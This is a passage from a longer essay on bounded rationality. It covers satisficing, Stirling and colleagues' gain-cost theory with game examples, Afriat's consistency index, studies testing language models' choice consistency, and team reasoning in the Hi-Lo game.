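A defender of the standard model can accept everything Simon said about effort and treat it as one more cost. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1952 that following the rules of rational choice takes time and trouble, which a real agent has reason to save. Many economists have since treated a boundedly rational agent as a maximiser once the model includes all the constraints on it.

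Suppose someone is selling a boat and receives offers one at a time. Each offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and waiting for another one costs 2. If the best offer so far is r, the next will improve on it by an average of (100 − r)²/200. This equals the cost of waiting when r = 80, so the seller should accept the first offer of 80 or more. To an observer, this rule looks exactly like satisficing with an aspiration level of 80. *We Are Optimizers* argues more generally that satisficing can serve overall optimality, so an optimal decision need not be a perfect one.

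Unlike Simon's procedure, this calculation explains where the 80 comes from. But it requires the seller to know the range of offers and the cost of waiting, and to solve an equation. Simon's agent satisfices because it can't do that sort of thing. Economists often reply that the seller only behaves as if it had solved the equation, but Simon wanted to know how agents actually search and what makes them stop.

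Leonard Savage saw that the cost of thinking also caused trouble for his own theory. For example, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π could fully satisfy Savage's conditions only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the bet could win. Savage wanted the theory to account for the cost of thinking, but he suspected that this would lead to a paradox.

### Two difficulties: setting the level and deciding how much to think

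Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, mainly criticise the use of aspiration levels. An agent that sets its level too low gives up gains it could easily have had, and if it sets the level too high, it may find that no option qualifies. To set a sensible level, the agent seems to need to know roughly what the best attainable result is, which satisficing was supposed to spare it from finding out. This criticism is a little unfair to Simon, since experience can supply a rough level and the agent can adjust it.

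The point about several agents is stronger. Suppose a harvester aspires to earn 17. If its partner takes 3, it can also take 3 and earn 18. If its partner takes 4, the most it can earn is 16, so no harvest is good enough. Whether 17 is a reasonable aspiration therefore depends on what the partner finds satisfactory, and the partner's aspiration depends on the harvester in the same way.

Other critics object to settling for less at all. Stirling (2003), in *Meliority*, describes this as perhaps the most salient criticism of Simon's approach. Thorstad discusses an extreme case that the philosopher Michael Slote defended, in which a woman selling her house could get a higher price with no extra delay or risk but asks for less because the lower price is satisfactory. Thorstad can't see how it is rational to turn down free money, since she could at least give it to charity. He seems right about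 this case, but it doesn't count against the hotel guest, who stops looking because looking takes effort. *Satisficing and substantive values* distinguishes two meanings of "good enough", above some absolute threshold and reasonably close to the best available, but somebody has to choose a number for either one.

The other difficulty is a regress. Thorstad illustrates it with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. Thinking about this takes time and effort, so she also has to decide how to think about it. She could make that decision in several ways too, some more laborious than others, so she has to decide how to decide how to think. Each step has the same justification as the one before, and there is no obvious place to stop.

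Adding the cost of thinking to the utility function doesn't end the regress, because working out the best amount of thinking also takes thought. Satisficing doesn't end it either, because an agent can still deliberate about what to aspire to, in what order to examine its options and when to settle for less. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that at some level the agent should simply stop deliberating and act. Thorstad agrees but notes that this claim needs an argument, because an agent who acts without further thought isn't guaranteed to do satisfactorily. Some theorists have instead tried to solve all the levels together by proving that the series of problems converges, but it is hard to believe that a limited agent faces a problem of that kind.

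Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. Booking a room is rational if no other room has a higher expected utility. Using a checklist is rational if no other way of deciding has a higher expected utility, taking effort into account. The hotel guest may therefore have used a rational method to make an irrational booking. People can deliberate only about the first few levels, so they probably face only a few decision problems, each of which can have its own solution.

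This is a good defence of maximising as a standard for judging what agents do, because the standard can be correct even when the agent cannot apply it. It gives limited help to an engineer who has to program a robot to stop deliberating, because the robot may be unable to apply the standard.

### Comparing an option's gains with its own costs

Stirling and colleagues explain their alternative by analogy with the three degrees of adjectives. Maximising belongs to the superlative degree, "best", because the agent has to rank each option against all the others. Following an approved procedure belongs to the positive degree, "good". The agent relies on a rule that experts recommend or that has worked before, but it can't check whether the result is adequate. Their alternative belongs to the comparative degree, "better", which lies between these two. The agent compares each option's gains with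 its costs, and the option is good enough if the gains are at least as great, an attitude they sum up as "You get what you pay for".

Weighing gains against costs had precedents in economics and philosophy. Economists had used cost–benefit analysis since the 1930s to decide whether a public project was worth its cost. The philosopher Isaac Levi had applied a similar comparison to beliefs. An inquirer whose sole aim was to avoid error would accept only safe, uninformative statements, such as that it will rain somewhere this year. Levi therefore weighed the probability that a statement is true against the informational value of rejecting it. Stirling and colleagues turned this into a theory of action by replacing truth with success and information with saving resources.

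The definitions are short. Suppose an agent has a finite list of options.

- **Selectability**, pS(u), is the share of success that the agent assigns to option u, ignoring its costs.
- **Rejectability**, pR(u), is the share of cost that the agent assigns to u, ignoring its benefits. The cost can be money, energy, risk or harm to others.
- **Boldness**, b, is the weight the agent gives to costs. At b = 1 it cares equally about succeeding and saving resources, and a higher b makes it readier to reject options in order to save resources.

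Selectabilities are never negative and add up to one over the whole list, and so do rejectabilities. They obey the mathematics of probability, although nothing random is going on. An option passes the test if

pS(u) ≥ b·pR(u).

If b is 1 or less, at least one option always passes. If none did, every pS(u) would be smaller than b·pR(u), and adding these up over the list would give 1 < b.

Stirling and colleagues add a second condition, that the option is not dominated. An option is dominated if another has at least as much selectability and less rejectability, or more selectability and no more rejectability. They call an option that meets both conditions a satisficing equilibrium, although it need not be a Nash equilibrium. If several options qualify, the agent needs another way to choose among them.

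The harvesting game shows how the test works, though they don't discuss it. Suppose a harvester expects its partner to take 3 and is considering taking 3, 4 or 4.5. It counts its own earnings as the gain and the loss its harvest causes its partner as the cost. The partner loses 3 for every unit the harvester takes.

| Harvest | Own earnings | pS | Partner's loss | pR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 18 | 0.309 | 9 | 0.261 |
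| **4** | 20 | 0.343 | 12 | 0.348 |
| **4.5** | 20.25 | 0.348 | 13.5 | 0.391 |

At b = 1, only a harvest of 3 passes. If b falls to 0.9, a harvest of 4 also passes, because 0.343 is more than 0.9 × 0.348 = 0.313, but 4.5 still narrowly fails. None of these three harvests dominates another. A harvest of 3 would dominate a harvest of 6, which also earns 18 but costs the partner twice as much.

So a harvester can be rational by this standard when it earns 18, even though it could have earned 20.25. If both harvesters apply the test with b = 1 and expect the other to take 3, both take 3. This result depends on treating the partner's loss as a cost, which a modeller has to justify in the same way as the weight *a* on the partner's earnings.

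### When a pair and its members disagree

When there are several agents, Stirling and colleagues assign selectability and rejectability scores to joint options, which specify what every agent does. They argue that in standard game theory an agent's preferences depend on what others do but not on what others want. In their theory, a modeller can build the joint scores from statements about how one agent's preferences depend on another's. Stirling and Teppo Felin later developed this approach into a theory of conditional preferences.

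In their small example, one agent chooses between u and u′ and the other between v and v′.

| Joint option | pS | pR | Passes at b = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(u, v)** | 0.28 | 0.30 | No |
| **(u, v′)** | 0.40 | 0.30 | Yes |
| **(u′, v)** | 0.30 | 0.20 | Yes |
| **(u′, v′)** | 0.02 | 0.20 | No |

As a group, the agents accept (u, v′) and (u′, v). To find which choices the first agent accepts on its own, we add the scores of the joint options that contain each choice. Option u has a selectability of 0.28 + 0.40 = 0.68 and a rejectability of 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, so the agent accepts it. Option u′ fails, with 0.32 and 0.40. For the second agent, v passes with 0.58 and 0.50, while v′ fails with 0.42 and 0.50.

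The first agent therefore accepts only u and the second accepts only v, but as a pair they reject (u, v). This happens because much of u's selectability comes from (u, v′) and more than half of v's comes from (u′, v), and the agents can't choose both combinations at once.

Stirling and colleagues suggest that the agents can resolve such a conflict by lowering b. At about 0.933, (u, v) just passes, since 0.28 = 0.933 × 0.30. The individuals still accept only u and v, so one option now satisfies the pair and both its members. Stirling and Moon's *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation* shows that lowering b far enough always produces such an option, because everything passes at b = 0. But an agent can refuse to lower b below some limit, and then the negotiation may fail. How far b has to fall measures how much the agents concede, not how rational they are.

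They also prove that if an agent finds one of its own choices, u, acceptable, then the group accepts at least one joint option that includes u. If every joint option containing u failed the test, adding up their scores would make u fail too. Stirling and colleagues describe this as giving everyone a seat at the negotiating table. The guarantee is weak, though, because the joint option may require the other agent to do something it finds unacceptable.

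Under the second condition, the pair should have ruled out the compromise in this example, (u, v), however low b is, because (u′, v) has more selectability (0.30 against 0.28) and less rejectability (0.20 against 0.30). Stirling and colleagues apply only the first condition here. If the pair and its members apply both, they can still all agree on (u′, v), but only once b falls to 0.8, where the first agent accepts u′ because 0.32 = 0.8 × 0.40. This compromise requires a larger concession than (u, v) did.

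### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Stirling and colleagues also apply the theory to the Prisoner's Dilemma. They assume each prisoner mainly wants a short sentence but gives some weight to the other's difficulties. They count shortening one's own sentence as success and lengthening the pair's sentences as cost.

Two numbers describe the prisoners' attitudes. The dissociation index α is the rejectability of mutual cooperation, and it is high when the prisoners want to go their separate ways. The vulnerability index β is the rejectability of mutual defection, and it is high when they will risk a long sentence in the hope of a shorter one for both. The sum of α and β can't exceed 1, and the two outcomes in which only one prisoner cooperates share the remaining rejectability equally.

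Stirling and colleagues then derive selectability from rejectability. If the prisoners put all their rejectability on mutual defection, they should select mutual cooperation. If they put it all on any other outcome, they should select mutual defection. This gives the following scores:

| Outcome | pS | pR |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | β | α |
| **Only the first cooperates** | 0 | (1 − α − β)/2 |
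| **Only the second cooperates** | 0 | (1 − α − β)/2 |
| **Both defect** | 1 − β | β |

With b = 1, the pair accepts mutual cooperation if β is at least α, and mutual defection if β is at most 1/2. It accepts both when α ≤ β ≤ 1/2.

For a single prisoner, cooperating has a selectability of β and a rejectability of α + (1 − α − β)/2, which simplifies to (1 + α − β)/2. Cooperating passes if its selectability is at least as high as its rejectability, which is true when β is at least (1 + α)/3. Above that threshold, defecting fails and the prisoner cooperates.

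Suppose α is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.4. If β is 0.3, the pair accepts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but each prisoner defects. If β is 0.45, the pair still accepts both outcomes, but each prisoner cooperates. If β is 0.6, the pair accepts only mutual cooperation. Purely self-interested prisoners, with α = 1 and β = 0, defect as they do in the standard model.

### Do the indices restate the answer?

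By definition, β measures how strongly the prisoners want to avoid mutual defection, so we should expect them to cooperate when β is high enough. But the theory also gives the exact threshold and shows that the pair may approve of cooperation when neither member will cooperate alone, and neither result is obvious from the definitions.

But this model leaves out the game's payoffs. In the standard game, a prisoner is tempted to defect because defecting against a partner who cooperates earns 5. Stirling and colleagues give that outcome no selectability, so the temptation that creates the dilemma doesn't count as a gain. The length of the sentences, whether twenty days or twenty years, matters only through any effect it has on α and β.

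The two prisoners also have the same α and β, although they are in separate cells and may never have met. Stirling and colleagues say such players implicitly form a joint opinion about cooperation, and they suggest ways to handle uncertainty about the indices. They don't explain how one trusting prisoner and one cynical prisoner would arrive at the same values.

An observer can estimate the weight *a* in the harvesting game from one season and use it to predict the next, whereas α and β apply only to the outcomes of one particular game. Someone who measured them for a pair of prisoners would need another theory to predict how the same two people would share a fishery. Andrew (2005), in *Satisficing Games and Decision Making*, a favourable review of Stirling's book on the subject, acknowledges that the approach needs "many rather arbitrary choices by the analyst". He accepts the argument that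 this is inevitable when modelling a poorly understood process, and that standard game theory does no better. That may be true of people's motives in general, but in the prisoners' game the standard model at least uses the prison sentences.

### Does the verdict on one option depend on the others?

The main attraction of the comparative standard is that an agent can judge an option by itself. Goodrich, Stirling and Boer (1999), in *Satisficing Revisited*, an earlier account of the theory, claim that one can tell whether an option is good enough "without reference to other options". (They mean the gain–cost test, since checking for dominated options obviously requires comparing them.)

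In the version where scores add up to one, this isn't true. The following example is not from Stirling and colleagues. Suppose an agent has two options, A and B, each with a gain of 1 and a cost of 1. Each has a selectability of 1/2 and a rejectability of 1/2, so both pass at b = 1. Adding an option C, with a gain of 8 and a cost of 1, raises the total gain to 10 and the total cost to 3.

| Option | Gain | Cost | pS | pR | Passes at b = 1? |
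|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | No |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | No |
| **C** | 8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | Yes |

A's gain still matches its cost, but A now fails. It would have failed even with a gain of 2, because 2/11 is less than 1/3. An agent might well prefer C, but then it is comparing A with C, as a maximiser would.

Options whose costs far exceed their gains can also pass. If A and B were the only options and each had a gain of 1 and a cost of 100, both would pass, since each would again have half of the gain and half of the cost. At b = 1 something always passes, however bad the whole list is, although Stirling and colleagues say that the accepted options contain "no bad choices". Similarly, if a harvester counted fuel as its only cost and used the same amount for each unit it took, its rejectabilities would be those in the table of harvests above, whether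 fuel was almost free or ruinously expensive.

Goodrich and colleagues avoid this problem by not requiring their measures of benefit and cost to add up to one. In their version, every option can fail, and the agent must then lower its standards or look for something new. But they need benefits and costs in comparable units, for which cost–benefit analysts use money. Stirling and colleagues got comparable units without money by making the scores add up to one, but this also makes the verdict on one option depend on the others. A modeller who wants to judge each option by itself needs a real common unit for gains and costs.

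### Could altered utilities do the same job?

A defender of the standard model may suspect that comparative rationality is utility maximisation under another name. Stirling and Moon anticipate the suggestion that a modeller could put concern for others into the utility function, but they dismiss it as a device to "trick individual rationality" into looking unselfish. Their dismissal is hard to accept, because utility in the modern sense never excluded such concern.

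They also prove a result that supports the defender. If any option passes the test, then the option with the largest value of pS(u) − b·pR(u) passes too. A maximiser that used this difference as its utility would therefore choose an option that the comparative standard allows whenever there is one. In the table of harvests, with b = 0.9, the difference is 0.074 for taking 3 and 0.030 for taking 4. The maximiser takes 3, while a comparative agent may take either. For a single choice, then, the comparative standard only adds permission to choose an option other than the one with the largest difference.

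Over several choices, this test can disagree with maximising a fixed utility function. Suppose the harvester's list is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5, with gains and costs as before. A harvest of 3 then has a selectability of 18/80.25 = 0.224 and a rejectability of 9/43.5 = 0.207, so it passes at b = 1. If we shorten the list to 1, 2 and 3, its selectability is 18/40 = 0.45 and its rejectability is 9/18 = 0.50, so it fails. No fixed utility function can produce both results, because an option that is among the best of five is also among the best of any three of them that include it.

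Defending the pattern by saying that 3 is a modest harvest when the others on the list are larger, and a greedy one when they are smaller, means giving up the claim that each option can be judged by itself. If gains and costs are on a fixed scale instead, most of the difference between the comparative standard and utility maximisation disappears. Assigning a utility of 1 to every option whose gains cover its costs, and 0 to every other option, gives the same verdicts whenever at least one option passes. When none does, a maximiser takes the least bad option on the list, while a comparative agent has a reason to look for options that aren't on it. This could matter for a robot that can ask for help or search for another route.

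### Evidence from drivers

Stirling and colleagues leave open whether people choose this way. They mention laboratory experiments in which strangers often cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma without communicating, but those results fit any theory in which people care about more than their own payoff.

Goodrich and colleagues offer more direct evidence from driving. They describe the familiar experience of following a slow car for miles along an almost empty road, then realising that one could easily have overtaken it. They argue that this wasn't irrational, because the benefits of following outweighed the costs and the driver had no need to consider anything else. Overtaking would have been better still, but they don't require dominated options to be removed. Stirling and colleagues later made this requirement part of their definition of equilibrium.

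Goodrich and colleagues put people in a driving simulator with cruise control on, and occasionally had another vehicle cut in front of them. The driver had to decide whether to brake or leave the car to the cruise control. The researchers estimated the benefit of carrying on from how fast the gap was closing while drivers were not braking, and the cost from how short the gap was, in seconds, when drivers began to brake. The theory predicts that a driver will brake when the benefit of carrying on falls below b times the cost.

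This rule misclassified about 10 per cent of the cases with b = 0.20 and about 13 per cent with b = 0.53, which balanced the different kinds of error more evenly. Goodrich and colleagues then repeated the experiment with professional drivers in real cars on a test track. In fifty trials, the rule with b = 0.21 predicted every case of braking and wrongly predicted braking once.

The rule is accurate, and the similar values of b in the simulator and on the track are encouraging. But Goodrich and colleagues chose b and estimated the benefit and cost curves from the same data they then classified, which tends to make a rule look better than it is. They also didn't compare the rule with a rival. A utility-maximising driver who valued carrying on at the estimated benefit and braking at b times the estimated cost would brake at the same moments. To distinguish the two theories, an experimenter would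 need to give people several acceptable options and see whether they keep choosing the best one when it is easy to find.

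## Comparing how rational different agents are

The driving experiments sorted single decisions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. To go further and call one driver more rational than another, we need a standard that both could in principle meet and a way to measure how far each falls short of it. The parameter b that Goodrich and colleagues fitted to their drivers can't be used for this comparison. It measures how much weight a driver gives to the drawbacks of carrying on, and a driver isn't more rational just for being more cautious.

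Researchers compare the rationality of adults and children, people and pigeons, and, more recently, people and language models. Their conclusions depend heavily on the standard of rationality they use.

### Does "rational" come in degrees?

The philosopher Roy Sorensen argued in 1991 that "rational" is an absolute term, like "flat". A table with one small bump isn't strictly flat, although it is flatter than a table with a large one. Likewise, an agent that makes any mistake isn't strictly rational. Many philosophers who study degrees of belief hold that a perfectly rational agent's degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. Together these two views imply that everyone is irrational, because nobody's degrees of confidence fully obey those laws.

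Agents can fall short of full rationality by different amounts. Suppose Cara is 70 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 40 per cent confident that it won't. If she pays what she thinks each bet is worth, she will pay 70 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it rains and 40 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will return a dollar, so she loses 10 cents whatever the weather. Dan, whose confidence levels are 70 and 35 per cent, loses 5 cents. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026), a proposal for testing language models, scores incoherence by the largest guaranteed loss relative to the size of the bets. Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* develops a general theory of degrees of incoherence for thinkers who can't be fully coherent but can get closer to it.

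"Rational" seems to work more like "flat" than like "tall". The standard for "tall" is different for toddlers and basketball players, and if the standard for "rational" shifted in the same way, ordinary people could avoid being called irrational. But suppose two adults are asked whether 17 + 26 = 43, and one is 70 per cent confident while the other is 50 per cent confident. The first is doing better, but we wouldn't call either of them rational about the sum, even by the standards of ordinary adults.

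A more recent proposal separates two uses of the word "rational". People who say that humans are rational animals mean that humans have a capacity to reason, which can be greater or smaller. People who call a particular belief rational are approving of it, and this use is absolute because it requires the best attitude available. What is available depends on the thinker. Someone who is 70 per cent confident in a difficult theorem after a fair effort may have no better attitude available, though an ideal reasoner would be certain. The proposal seems to match common sense about both cases, but it leaves open how much effort counts as fair.

 

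Calling one agent "more rational" than another can make sense even if "rational" is an absolute term, provided that one specifies an ideal and the units for measuring each agent's distance from it.

### Measuring inconsistency in money

Utilities can't be compared between agents, so we can't say which of two agents wasted more utility through its choices. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the economist Sydney Afriat avoided this problem by measuring the inconsistency of an agent's choices as a share of its budget.

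Suppose an agent spends its whole budget on a bundle of goods at given prices. By Samuelson's definition of revealed preference, that bundle ranks at least as high as any other the agent could have afforded. These rankings can be chained, so if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if A ranks at least as high as B, directly or through a chain, the agent never buys B when A would have cost strictly less. An agent that did so could have bought A and had money left over.

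Afriat proved that a finite set of such choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with the quantity of every good fits them all. So, as Andrews points out, if an agent passes the GARP test, no further test of the same choices can show that it wasn't maximising utility.

The following agent fails. It has a budget of 10 on two occasions.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
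|---|---|---|---|
| **2 and 1** | 4 and 2 | 10 | 8 |
| **1 and 2** | 2 and 4 | 10 | 8 |

On each occasion the agent could have bought the other bundle and kept 2. Its choices therefore rank each bundle strictly above the other, and no utility function can do that. (It also buys more of whichever good is dearer.)

Afriat's index measures how bad the contradiction is. We shrink the budgets by a factor e, so that a bundle counts as affordable only if it costs no more than e times what the agent spent. If e is 0.9, the limit is 9, the rejected bundles still count as affordable, and the contradiction remains. Once e drops below 0.8, the limit is under 8, the rejected bundles no longer count as affordable, and the contradiction disappears. The index is this threshold value of e, here 0.8. An agent that satisfies GARP scores 1.

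A contradiction disappears as soon as any one of its comparisons does, so if one of the rejected bundles had cost 5 instead of 8, the index would still be 0.8. When there are several contradictions, the one that is hardest to remove determines the index.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Most empirical papers take a score of 0.8 to mean that the agent wastes 20 per cent of its income, according to *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021). This happens to be true in the example above, where the agent could have bought the same goods for 16 instead of 20 by buying each bundle at the other occasion's prices. But Echenique gives another pair of purchases that also scores 0.8, where the same swap saves 35 per cent. A trader who made the swap could keep the savings, much like the dealer who exploited the stamp collector. An alternative measure, the money pump index,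 records that sum instead.

Echenique's deeper objection is that waste means getting something that one could have had for less, and that something can't be utility, because no utility function fits the agent's choices. In *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024), Matthew Polisson and John Quah defend a more careful reading, which is that by some utility function, the agent could never have done better while spending over 20 per cent less. Echenique accepts this reading and would like applied researchers to use its wording.

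Echenique also doubts that the index can rank agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each have two sets of tastes. With one, they spend a tenth of their budget on the first good and nine tenths on the second, and with the other they do the reverse. Alice switches tastes once in ten purchases, while Bob switches every time. At the prices in his example, both score 0.8, though Alice is surely more consistent. An index that instead measures the largest share of choices that are consistent with each other gives Alice 0.9 and Bob 0.5. So even when everyone agrees that utility maximisation is the ideal, the choice of measure can determine which agent counts as closer to it.

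### GPT-3.5 and human subjects

The best-known use of Afriat's index on a machine is now a piece of history. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each task it divided 100 points between two goods with different prices. The goods came from four areas:

- **Risk:** two accounts, only one of which would pay out.
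- **Time:** money today and money in a month.
- **Social:** money for oneself and money for a stranger.
- **Food:** meat and tomatoes.

The researchers did a hundred runs of 25 tasks in each of four areas, for a total of 10,000 decisions. They gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative American sample, some of whom saw the altered versions described below. To check that the test was hard to pass by chance, they also simulated agents that chose at random, and 99.9 per cent of these violated GARP.

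| Area | GPT-3.5 | People | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| **Time** | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| **Social** | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| **Food** | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, GPT-3.5 scored higher than people in every area. Its scores fell in every area when the researchers stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the budgets were identical. In the social tasks, 88 of the 100 runs then scored below 0.9. Offering eleven ready-made divisions instead of a free choice also lowered its scores. People became less consistent too, but by a smaller amount.

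Chen and colleagues guess that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as an equal split, when a task looked unfamiliar. The experiment shows that one model answered one version of a simple task more consistently than people did, which is a narrower claim than that GPT is more rational than people. The model's answers also changed a lot when the task was reworded, even though the budgets stayed the same.

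### Newer models, and shoppers

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with four later models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.994 and 1, even when they had to pick from a list. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with a list and worse still when all 25 tasks came in a single message. In that format, Qwen's score on risk fell from 0.980 to 0.739. The larger models therefore didn't show the earlier weakness with lists, but Wang and colleagues didn't retest the rewording of prices.

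They also found that telling a model to act as a person of a certain age or occupation didn't affect its consistency. Andrews cites another 2025 experiment in which roles such as "economist" reduced it substantially. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

Nobody seems to have published an Afriat score for the leading models of 2026, but researchers have run related tests on recent models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) scores models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, the axioms of expected utility theory. According to Andrews, violations were widespread, but models that did more reasoning before answering had far fewer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models are highly coherent about economic content, which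 it sharply distinguishes from being unaffected by features with no economic meaning.

Moral choices went less well. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models twelve sets of dilemmas each. In 36 of the 60 cases, a single ranking of moral principles could account for the model's choices. Only 8 of the 60 passed a stricter test, which required the model to follow its ranking at least nine times in ten. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a single ranking. (Whether such models have coherent goals is a larger question than whether their answers fit a ranking.)

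A person's score in one setting is also a poor guide to their score in another. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the GPT experiment, compared two years of purchase records for 1,055 supermarket customers with the same customers' choices in a risk task. The average scores were almost the same, 0.946 in the shop and 0.941 in the task, but a customer's score in one did not predict their score in the other.

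Noise may be part of the reason. A statistical test could distinguish 77 per cent of the customers from random choosers in the risk task, but only 23 per cent in the shop. In the laboratory, a second group's scores on risk, social and food tasks were correlated, but only weakly. The supermarket study also somewhat eases Echenique's worry, because Afriat's index and three alternatives ranked the customers in broadly similar ways. But it undermines the idea that a person has a single degree of rationality that any good test would detect.

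### Perfect scores for poor rules

An agent that always spends half its budget on each of two goods satisfies GARP at any prices and scores 1, even though it ignores what the goods are for. At prices of 2 and 1 with a budget of 10, for example, it buys 2.5 units of the first good and 5 of the second. It satisfies GARP because its choices are the same as those of an agent that maximises the product of the two quantities.

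Chen and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in the GPT experiment. They checked that the model bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose, and it did so more reliably than people. But the half-and-half agent passes that check perfectly. GPT-3.5 shifted some of its spending towards the cheaper good, so it wasn't simply following that agent's rule. But unlike most shoppers, it treated meat and tomatoes as almost exactly equal in value, and having no strong tastes probably makes it easier to be consistent.

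In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Gemini-3.1-Pro role-played a student choosing between hotel rooms and always took the cheapest one, regardless of comfort. These choices would pass any test of consistency, but a student might object to them after learning what an extra dollar would have bought.

Defenders of the standard model use consistency to find out whether an agent has a utility function, and have never claimed that having one makes its choices good. Andrews makes the same point about language models, whose beliefs and utilities could be coherent and terrible. Researchers go wrong when they call a consistency score a measure of decision quality.

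### Fit between a rule and its environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer judges rules by how well they work where agents use them, a standard he calls ecological rationality. *Rationality wars* (Hortal, 2025) contrasts this with the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who treated logic and probability as the correct standard everywhere and classified departures from it as errors. Both sides trace their ideas to Simon, who compared a decision maker to an ant whose path across a beach looks erratic until one notices the bumps in the sand.

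The two sides can disagree about what matters in the same habit. For example, people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman granted that this clue is useful, since common things are usually easier to recall, but they stressed the mistakes people make when examples are memorable for other reasons. Gigerenzer would ask how often the clue misleads people in the situations where they rely on it.

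How well the half-and-half rule works depends heavily on the environment. Suppose an agent following it has 10 to spend on fencing for a rectangular plot, where a metre of length costs 2 and a metre of width costs 1. The agent buys 2.5 metres of length and 5 of width, which gives the largest area it can afford. If the goods are instead two brands of the same rice, at the same prices, the agent gets 7.5 bags, when buying only the cheaper brand would have got 10. If they are nuts and bolts that are useful only in pairs, it gets 2.5 pairs instead of 3.33. The agent scores 1 on Afriat's index in all three cases, but it achieves the best possible result with the fencing and only three quarters of it with the rice and with the nuts and bolts.

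This is a serious challenge to using consistency as a measure of rationality, but a less serious one to maximisation. To say that the rule fails with rice, we had to know that the agent wanted as much rice as possible. Thorstad, who judges a way of deciding separately from the choice it produces, can accommodate most of what Gigerenzer says. Ecological rationality adds that a rule can only be judged relative to an environment, so an agent can become less rational by moving to a different one.

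Tests of software agents increasingly measure success directly. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) rewards an agent for a correct answer, subtracts the cost of the tools it used, and applies an infinite penalty for going over budget. If the reward is 10, an agent that finds the answer with a search costing 2 scores 8, while one that asks a human expert at a cost of 9 scores 1. Both agents answer correctly, but the second is wasteful by a clear standard, because the designers fixed the goal.

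*Machine Spirits* (2026) applies another standard, whether models trading in a simulated market forecast an asset's fundamental price. Gemini-3-Flash always did so exactly, and GPT-5 Mini came close. In seven other models, at least 79 per cent of the agents made biased forecasts. Qwen3-14B produced price bubbles with reasoning switched on but none with it switched off. So extra reasoning, which seems to help models satisfy the axioms of expected utility, doesn't guarantee a better result in a market.

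### Comparing species and machines

In *Meanings of Rationality* (2006), the zoologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three standards of rationality that different disciplines apply to animals. Philosophers and psychologists usually call behaviour rational if it comes from sound reasoning. Economists call it rational if the choices are consistent. Biologists can call it rational if it maximises fitness, roughly the animal's success in passing on its genes, in the conditions in which its species evolved.

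An agent can meet some of these standards and fail others, in any combination. A moth that always flies to the brightest light is consistent, but in a garden full of lamps this behaviour kills it. A bird that prefers one food when hungry and another when full will look inconsistent to an experimenter who doesn't record its hunger, though its behaviour may suit its needs well. A person can reason correctly from false reports and still make a disastrous choice.

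Consistency is the easiest of the three to compare across kinds of agent, because it can be measured from choices alone. Economists have run budget experiments on children, monkeys, rats and pigeons, and one could run them on an ant colony. Afriat's index is a share of a budget, so using it doesn't require comparing a rat's utility with a person's. Comparing scores is meaningful if the agents face equivalent budgets, random choosers would fail the test, and the ranking stays the same when the wording or layout changes. The scores then rank only the agents' consistency on those tasks.

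Comparing how successful two agents are requires a shared goal. Two programs that forecast the same price share a goal, as do a person and a program that answer the same question within a budget, but a pigeon and a chatbot do not. Biologists can use fitness as a common goal for living things, but it applies to software only where somebody copies the successful programs and deletes the rest, as Klein and colleagues did in their bargaining simulation.

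Reasoning is the hardest to compare, because different processes can produce the same choices. The half-and-half agent buys the same fencing as a farmer who has worked out the best shape for a field. To show that one of them reasoned better, a researcher would have to change the problem and see which one adapts, or find a way to examine the process itself.

Even a shared goal may not be enough to compare how rational agents are when they affect one another. A harvester that always takes 3 and one that always takes 4 are equally consistent, and both want to earn as much as they can. When they meet, the one that takes 4 earns more, but two that take 3 each earn more than two that take 4. Which of them is more successful therefore depends on which agents they interact with.

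## What should we do? Reasoning as members of a group

If two harvesters each ask "What should I do, given what my partner will probably do?", each takes 4 and earns 16. If they ask "What should we do?", they can see that they would each earn 18 if both took 3. Several economists and philosophers think an individual can rationally ask the second question and then do its part in the answer, which they call team reasoning. Much of their case rests on a game in which neither player is tempted to cheat.

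### The Hi-Lo game

Two players choose High or Low at the same time, without talking to each other.

| | Column chooses High | Column chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In experiments almost everyone chooses High, and most people find the choice too obvious to need an argument. But best-reply reasoning doesn't justify choosing High over Low, because both choosing High and both choosing Low are Nash equilibria. If both choose Low, a player who switched alone would get 0 instead of 1.

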